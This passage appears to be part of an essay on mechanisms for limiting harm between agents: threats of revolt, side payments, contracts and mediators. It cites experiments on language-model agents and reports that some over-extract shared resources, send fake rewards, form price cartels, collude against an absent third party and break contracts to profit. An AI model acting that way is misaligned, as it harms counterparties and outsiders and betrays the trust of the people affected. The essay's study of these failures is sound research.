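In Archipelago, the revolt is automatic. If the victims instead choose whether to revolt, they need a reason to do it, because a revolt usually hurts them too. *Theory of Political Transitions*, by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, describes a society in which a rich elite holds political power and makes concessions to the poor to prevent a revolution. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2026) derives the condition under which the threat is real.

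Let θ be the elite's share of total income and μ the share of the economy that a revolution would destroy for good. Without a revolution, the citizens have 1 − θ of the original total. After one, the elite has nothing and the citizens have 1 − μ. They prefer to revolt if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which means that

θ > μ.

If the elite takes 60% of income, the citizens get 40%. A revolution that destroyed half the economy would leave the citizens with 50% of the original income, so the elite has to concede something. If a revolution would destroy 70% of the economy, the citizens would be left with 30%, and the elite can safely ignore them.

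When no designer has set a limit on harm, the threat of revolt can set one. If C would lose 8 by revolting, C will tolerate any loss up to 8, so the producers can impose losses up to that amount. The threat therefore gives the least protection to victims who would lose the most by revolting.

An elite that must concede something offers only what Acemoglu calls "just sufficient to stop a revolution", and only while the threat lasts. In the model, citizens can organise a revolution only in some periods. Suppose that they have 40 now and would have 50 after a revolution, that the elite can pay them at most 20 in any period, and that each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the citizens can organise in half of all periods, paying them 18.2 in each of those periods prevents a revolution. If they can organise in only a tenth, even payments of 20 leave them with the equivalent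 of a steady income of 43.8, which is less than the 50 they would have after a revolution. They therefore revolt as soon as they can, although a payment of slightly more than 10 in every period would have left both sides better off.

The citizens refuse because they know the elite won't keep its promise. Acemoglu's remedy is to give the citizens the vote, which turns a passing threat into lasting power. Permanently counting C in the producers' scores would serve the same purpose. The model also makes revolt easier than it is likely to be in practice, since every revolution succeeds and only those who take part can share in the gains.

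But people sometimes punish even when it doesn't pay. In *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (Bosman and van Winden, 2000), 78 participants in Amsterdam earned money in a half-hour computer task, usually 15 guilders (about $7.50), and were then paired as taker and responder. The taker chose a take rate *t*, the share of the responder's earnings to claim. The responder could then destroy any share *d* of those earnings before the taker collected. If the responder had earned *Y*, the taker gained *t*(1 − *d*)*Y* and the responder kept (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*)*Y*.

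A responder who cares only about money never destroys anything at a take rate below 100%. But revenge costs the responder less as the take rate rises. To make the taker lose one guilder, a responder gives up 1 guilder at a take rate of 50%, 43 cents at 70% and 11 cents at 90%. The table groups the 39 pairs by take rate.

| Take rate | Pairs | Responders who destroyed earnings | Taker's average gain, in guilders |
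|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50% | 13 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 60 to 67% | 7 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 8.2 |
| 75 to 100% | 8 | 5 | 4.6 |

The average take rate was 58.5%. Eight responders destroyed earnings, and seven of them destroyed everything or almost everything. This threat made the highest take rates a bad choice, but takers did best by claiming about two thirds of the responder's earnings, just below the rate at which responders began to destroy. Like the producers, the takers had a limit to stay under, though it is only approximate because there were so few pairs.

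### Players with nothing to lose

Once A has dumped its waste downstream, B can set off the revolt by dumping too. If B has its own score, this threat isn't credible, because B would give up 6 points to carry it out. If only rank counts, B is already losing and gives up nothing, and if the revolt counts as a tie, B gains by revolting.

Revolt is certain when each producer's score is its own earnings minus its rival's. A producer that dumps alone scores 9 − 6 = 3, and its rival scores −3. If both dump or both stay clean, each scores 0. Dumping is therefore better whatever the other does, so both dump and lose all their earnings to the revolt. The threat of revolt doesn't deter them because both would lose the same amount, leaving their relative scores unchanged.

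This problem also arises in semi-cooperative board games, in which players share a common danger but only one can win. League of Gamemakers' *Semi-cooperative Games* describes players who realise they can't win and so make everyone lose, which turns their own loss into a tie. The essay *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* calls this spite and says one spiteful player is enough to break such a game. Both accounts are based on experience of play, not controlled tests.

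The threat can also do some good. One commenter on the essay would respond to it by keeping the scores close, so that the opponent still felt there was a chance of winning. In the pond example, if A believes that B will dump whenever A does, A can't get ahead by dumping, so C is safer. But B can also use the threat to get something for itself, such as a turn at dumping in the next round, and C then loses 8 whichever of them dumps.

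The designers' remedies mostly weaken the revolt. League of Gamemakers suggests leaving out any ending in which everyone loses. One designer planned a game called Eat the Earth, in which the richest player wins when the planet can no longer support life. This stops losing players from ruining the game for everyone, but it removes the players' reason to protect the planet. Another suggestion is to let players leave early with what they have collected. A producer could then dump, take its 9 points and leave before the revolt.

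In the Cold War game Twilight Struggle, the player whose turn it is when nuclear war breaks out loses and the other wins, so a trailing player can't use war to bring down the leader. However, the essay describes a loophole in which some cards let a player force a war during the opponent's turn, which makes the opponent lose. A similar rule for the producers could set a producer's score to zero only if that producer pushes C's loss past 8. B could no longer ruin A, but A could dump first and keep its 9 points whatever B did afterwards. If the rule instead deducted points from each producer for its own part of the damage, it would be a charge for harm and no longer a revolt.

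Other remedies give players something to gain besides finishing first. One of Archipelago's optional rules removes the Separatist and rewards the players who give most during crises. The rulebook recommends it for groups that want a lower risk of revolt. Another commenter compares two games in which everyone can lose but only one player can win. In Castle Panic, the players defend one tower together, and groups hardly cared who had the most points. In a Doctor Who game with a race track, players kept deciding that if they couldn't win, nobody would. The commenter attributes the difference to how the games are presented. Language models are also sensitive to how a game is presented, so it may influence them in the same way.

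Removing the Separatist card is easy in a board game, but in real life a designer may not know who would profit from a collapse. Suppose a third firm, D, would take over the customers of A and B if they failed. Once A has used up the harm to C that the limit allows, D can bring down A and B by harming C a little more. The revolt rule then gives D a new reason to harm C.

### What language models have shown so far

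No published experiment appears to have let AI agents respond to harm by wiping out everyone's score. Borah's study is one of several that come close, because a collapsed pool ends everyone's earnings, including the king's. That prospect did not restrain most kings. With a king, four copies of GPT-4o-mini earned a total of 42 over the whole game, compared with 1,032 among equals, so the king was far worse off than an ordinary member of an equal group.

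The kings failed even though the models could understand the choice. When Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that paid more in total, they answered correctly at least 92% of the time. In games where the pool survived, GPT-4o's kings did hold back for most of the game, then took a large share in the final round. A revolt rule depends on a powerful agent acting on its long-term score, and many of these models did not.

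The rule also depends on the victims being willing to revolt, unless the revolt is automatic. In Bosman and van Winden's experiment, irritation and contempt drove people to destroy their own earnings. Teo found no comparable reaction in Qwen models that could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. At every model size, the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it dealt out in the next. The threat of revolt would do little to restrain a king that knew its victims would behave this way.

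Voting is a milder response to a bad ruler than revolt. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of language-model agents fished a lake for up to six cycles. Before each cycle, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive each proposed a policy, and the other agents elected one of them. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still decided how much to catch.

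Across all simulations, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. Much of this gain came from having a leader, whether elected or fixed. In the main GPT-4o test, groups survived for 1.9 cycles without a leader, 3.8 with a fixed one and 4.5 with an elected one. Elections mainly protected the groups from bad leaders. A fixed competitive leader ruined the lake in 1.1 cycles on average, while a fixed leader who cared about the group kept it going for 5.8, longer than the elected leaders did.

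Competitive candidates often received no votes, but they kept fishing after losing. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive one still caught about 11.5 units a cycle, when a sustainable share was about 6. The voters could not limit its catch or end the game. Catches were also less equal than under fixed leaders.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) let agents expel one another. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish a round. An agent that fell short and had no savings left starved and dropped out. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs, previewed each law's effects and passed laws by majority vote. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member.

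When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them. The evidence for this gain is fairly weak, because the gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28, enough for four agents but not for five. Laws then made almost no difference, with 2.5% of groups avoiding starvation, compared with none without laws.

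The agents had thought of expelling someone. Across all versions, about 17% of proposed laws would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then had agents vote on different versions of one law. It passed 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. Most voters described the expulsion in their own words when they saw the full program, so they hadn't overlooked it.

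This suggests that agents would accept a revolt rule more readily before it had a victim than during a crisis, which favors settling the limit in advance. But it also calls for caution, because they may approve a rule without thinking much about whom it will ruin. The evidence is indirect, since Rehm's agents were voting on how to cope with a shortage, and the agent they would have expelled need not have harmed anyone. Agents might be quicker to act against a king who was emptying the lake.

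Rehm also tried a version of the shortage with a dictator, a single agent that could pass laws without a vote. Every proposed expulsion then became law, but only 15% of groups avoided starvation. More groups, 27.5%, avoided it with a shared reserve of 100 units. Almost all the groups the reserve saved kept all five members, because the agents used it to support those who fell short and rarely proposed expelling anyone.

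## Can agents pay each other not to do harm?

C could pay the producers to stop instead of threatening them. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase for the idea behind payments between AI agents. Coase argued in 1960 that this kind of harm goes both ways, since C suffers if the producers dump and the producers lose income if they can't. If both sides can bargain at no cost and rely on the result, they will settle on the outcome with the highest total, and who has the right to decide will affect only who pays.

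### Who pays whom?

Suppose a ban keeps waste out of the pond, and C can pay in the same units the producers earn. Each load dumped downstream gains a producer 3 and costs C 8. If the producers need C's consent, C won't accept less than 8 and no producer will offer more than 3, so nobody dumps. If the producers can dump without asking, C does better by paying each of them between 3 and 8 a load to stop, so again nobody dumps.

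| | A | B | C | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 9 | 9 | −16 | 2 |
| Producers need C's consent | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| No consent needed, C pays 3 each | 9 | 9 | −6 | 12 |
| No consent needed, C pays 7 each | 13 | 13 | −14 | 12 |

The river is clean in the last three rows, but in the last two the producers profit from being able to do harm. A payment above 3 makes dumping unprofitable, but C now pays for a clean river that it would get for free if the producers needed consent to dump. Another firm could also move upstream just to collect the same payment.

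Now suppose there is no ban and A and B bargain without C. Each agrees to pay the other 5 if it dumps in the pond. If B stays clean, A gets 5 from dumping in the pond, 6 from clean production and 9 from dumping downstream. Both therefore dump downstream, as they would under a ban on pond dumping. But nobody has to impose this contract, because it raises each producer's result from 5 to 9.

### Contracts between learning agents

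An agent that promises to pay another may be able to break the promise once the other has done its part, so Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied binding contracts in *Get It in Writing*. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward the agents will transfer to each other for each situation and set of actions. The contract can also include a payment on signing. Every payment to one agent comes from another, so the payments add nothing to the total reward. Any agent can veto the contract, and they then play the original game. If they all accept, they can still choose any action, but the payments follow automatically.

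In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5, so when only one defects, both end up with −1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. If the other player cooperates, cooperating now earns −1 and defecting earns −1.5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns −1.5 and defecting earns −2. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

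Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It assumes that the agents can see the full state of the game, that only one of them proposes contracts, and that a contract can attach a large enough payment to any action in any situation. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats yields the highest total reward the agents could achieve.

The proof depends on what the proposer can keep. An agent will sign only if it gets at least as much as it would without the contract, so the most that proposer *i* can get is

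*V*ᵢ = *W*\* − Σ *V*ⱼ, summed over every agent *j* except *i*.

Here *W*\* is the highest possible total and *V*ⱼ is what agent *j* would get without a contract. The proposer gets this amount only if its contract maximises the total, so it has an incentive to find such a contract.

This total includes only the payoffs of the agents that have to sign. Without a contract, A and B both dump in the pond and get 5 each. If A needs only B's signature, the best total is 18, from dumping downstream, and A can leave B with 5 and keep 13. If C also has to sign, the best total is 12. B still gets 5, C gets 0 and A keeps 7, so A would rather leave C out.

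Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in several games, including Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water. An agent could propose a payment of up to 0.2 to whoever cleared each piece of waste, with the other agents splitting the cost. A standard learning method did poorly with four or eight agents, perhaps because a proposer can't judge a contract until the agents have learned how to act under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents under random contracts for nine tenths of the training, then froze their behaviour in the game and trained only their proposals and votes.

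With this method, the agents earned more in Cleanup than agents that learned separately or could only give each other gifts. They also did at least as well as a single controller that chose all the agents' actions, which is hard to train because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The researchers had already decided that the contract would pay for cleaning, so the agents only had to work out how much.

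### Payments without a contract

Agents can also learn to pay each other without a contract. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues let each agent decide how much to reward the others for their actions, as well as how to act itself. Each agent pays the others, observes how they behave after learning from the payments, and then adjusts its payments to increase its own reward from the game minus what it paid out.

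In Cleanup with two agents, one learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined total came close to that of a central controller. Late in training, however, the collector also paid a test agent that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suggest that the collector had forgotten the difference between hitting and missing because its real partner no longer missed.

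Payments also let one agent take advantage of another. Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner that couldn't pay, in the same prisoner's dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues used. The paying agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. Their combined score was about −3, compared with −2 if both had cooperated. A payment just above 1 is enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the partner. It leaves the partner with about −2, the same as if both had defected, and the payer with about −1.

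Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, showed how a dishonest robot can exploit this method. In one test, the robot kept paying the others but ignored all payments it received, so they could not buy its cooperation, and it earned more than they did. In Escape Room, where somebody has to go through the door while others pull the lever, this did no damage, and the group learned the best solution sooner. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the robot's gain reduced the group's total reward.

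In another test, the robot sent the others a fake reward of 50 whatever they did, although the most they could earn in Escape Room was 10. Every action now seemed equally good to them, so they stopped learning and the group's success rate collapsed. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that a central unit could manage the payments. A contract like those of Christoffersen and colleagues would also discourage fake rewards, because the sender would lose whatever the recipient gained. But neither a contract nor a fine can restrain an agent whose score leaves out the payments.

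### Mediators

A mediator is an outside party that helps agents reach a better outcome. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) describe several kinds, including one that promises payments it never has to make. In their example, two companies each choose a format for negotiations between their AI agents. They get 5 and 3 if both choose ordinary language, and 3 and 5 if both choose a structured format, but each loses 2 if their formats differ. The mediator promises the first company a bonus of 6 if it chooses language while the second chooses the structured format. The first company would then get 4 instead of losing 2, which is more than the 3 it would get by matching the second company's format, so it chooses language whatever the second company does. The second company also chooses language to avoid a mismatch, so the mediator pays nothing.

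The same method would get both producers to connect to the treatment plant, even though connecting alone lowers their shared score by 1 point. The mediator could promise 2 points to any producer that connects alone. Connecting would then be better whatever the other did, and once both had connected, neither could claim the points. But the mediator can avoid giving out points only if the desired outcome is already an equilibrium. Staying clean is not an equilibrium when the producers have separate scores, because each can gain 4 points by dumping in the pond, so the mediator would have to actually give them points to keep them clean.

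A mediator can also act for the agents. Suppose it keeps both producers clean if both delegate their choice to it, but dumps in the pond on a producer's behalf if only that producer delegates. When B delegates, A gets 6 by delegating too and at most 5 by staying out. This requires no payments, and neither producer can take advantage of the other's restraint. But if A and B can design the mediator themselves, they will prefer one that dumps downstream for both, which gives them 9 each.

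### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators and contracts with two mechanisms that rely on future rounds. They tested every combination of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning).

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who chose it and minus 2 for the other, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both choose 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players can each contribute a point. Each contributed point grows to 1.5 and is split equally among the three, so a contributor gets back only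 half of their own point.

The researchers then changed each game in one of four ways:

- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw what everyone had done in the last three.
- Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent actions. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved with others.
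- Under mediation, each player proposed a mediator, the players voted, and each decided whether to delegate to the winner.
- Under contracts, they did the same with proposed payments, which took effect only if everyone accepted.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach it in an equilibrium of the changed game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation work only if another round is likely enough. Under repetition, everyone can cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. In their prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so a 50% chance of another round is enough.

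In the proof for contracts, each cooperator collects a fixed payment from every other player. If the payment is 2, a lone defector's score falls from 3 to 1, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. When everyone cooperates, the payments cancel. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

In practice, some mechanisms worked much better than others. The table shows the models' average payoff on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

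| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
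| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

The trust figures overstate cooperation because the two players have a combined 20 points whether the second player shares or keeps everything.

Contracts and mediation did best partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. A good contract also makes the next decision easy, because cooperating can then be a player's best choice whatever the others do. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator.

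Repeating the games had much less effect when partners changed. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A fuller record of a partner's past play made cooperation less common, and so did showing more past rounds, possibly because the models handle long histories badly. In theory, the fuller record should help, because it shows whether a partner defected selfishly or to punish a defector.

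The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out the models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal. Selection changed the mix of models but not how any of them behaved. It also favours whatever raises the players' own scores, so it would spread the contract between A and B that sends the waste to C.

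### Extortion

If victims pay to avoid harm, agents have a reason to threaten it. Suppose a new firm upstream threatens to dump unless C pays 5. The firm would lose 1 by dumping, and C would lose 8. If C refuses, the firm does better by not dumping. C can therefore safely ignore the threat unless the firm has committed itself in advance, for example by running a program it can't alter, or wants a reputation that will frighten other victims. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others.

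The best reply to this objection is to require C's consent for any dumping, so that C doesn't have to pay for clean water. If that isn't possible, C could offer payments only to producers that were already dumping. This would keep new firms from moving in to collect, but it would also reward past harm. Producers that expected such an offer would start dumping early to qualify.

### Unequal bargaining power

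Under Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the proposer keeps the entire gain and everyone else is no better off. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because the result may fall short of the highest possible total reward. Limiting the payments would be fairer, but it can reduce the total.

Even so, contracts can help the weaker side. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language models on a board game in which each move used up a coloured chip. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed its help. When the players agreed in advance which squares they would supply chips for, and a program enforced the agreement, the weaker player's reward was 68% higher than without a contract. The stronger player's reward did not change significantly.

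Contracts that transferred points were less equal. On 39% of these boards, only one player received anything from the other. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it finished 7.4 points ahead on average, in a game where reaching the goal was worth 20 points. The models were fairly old and each played only against a copy of itself, so a strong model might do much better against a weak one.

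An agent that signs a contract also doesn't necessarily benefit from it. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages varied a lot between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

### Absent parties

No game in Tewolde and colleagues' study includes an outsider, so the study doesn't test whether contracts shift harm to outsiders. The traveler's dilemma suggests how that could happen. In the standard story, two sellers choose prices, so cooperating means forming a price cartel, as language models did in Vending-Bench Arena. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' study saw only numbers and points, so they did not knowingly agree to overcharge anyone. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could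 support collusion.

One reply is to require C's signature on any contract that affects the river. This is harder if C stands for many people, because each would rather let the others pay. They could appoint an agent to bargain for all of them. Wyse and colleagues cite economists who expect AI agents to make bargaining much cheaper, which would help such groups, but would also make it cheaper for A and B to reach an agreement without them. Requiring signatures also leaves out people not yet born, who can't sign contracts.

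### The cost of enforcement

Contracts in these experiments were mostly enforced automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts without automatic enforcement. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played customers and suppliers under 11-week catering contracts. Their partners were programs that kept to the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

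The models had instructions to maximise their own results. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both instructions, the models also earned less, and as suppliers they earned substantially less than a program that kept its contracts. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to omit them, which is why Sajja and colleagues expect that contracts between AI agents will need real institutions behind them.

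Automatic enforcement is an alternative, but it requires precise terms. Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted at every move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games under these contracts, compared with 79% under contracts in code and 61% with no contract. Players with ordinary-language contracts relied on the agreement and stopped making the extra trades they still needed.

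Somebody also has to watch the river and collect the payments. Stopping both producers from dumping downstream raises welfare from 2 to 12, so enforcement is worthwhile if it costs less than 10 a round. C loses 16 without a deal, so if C has to pay for enforcement as well as paying each producer 3, C will agree only if enforcement costs less than 10.
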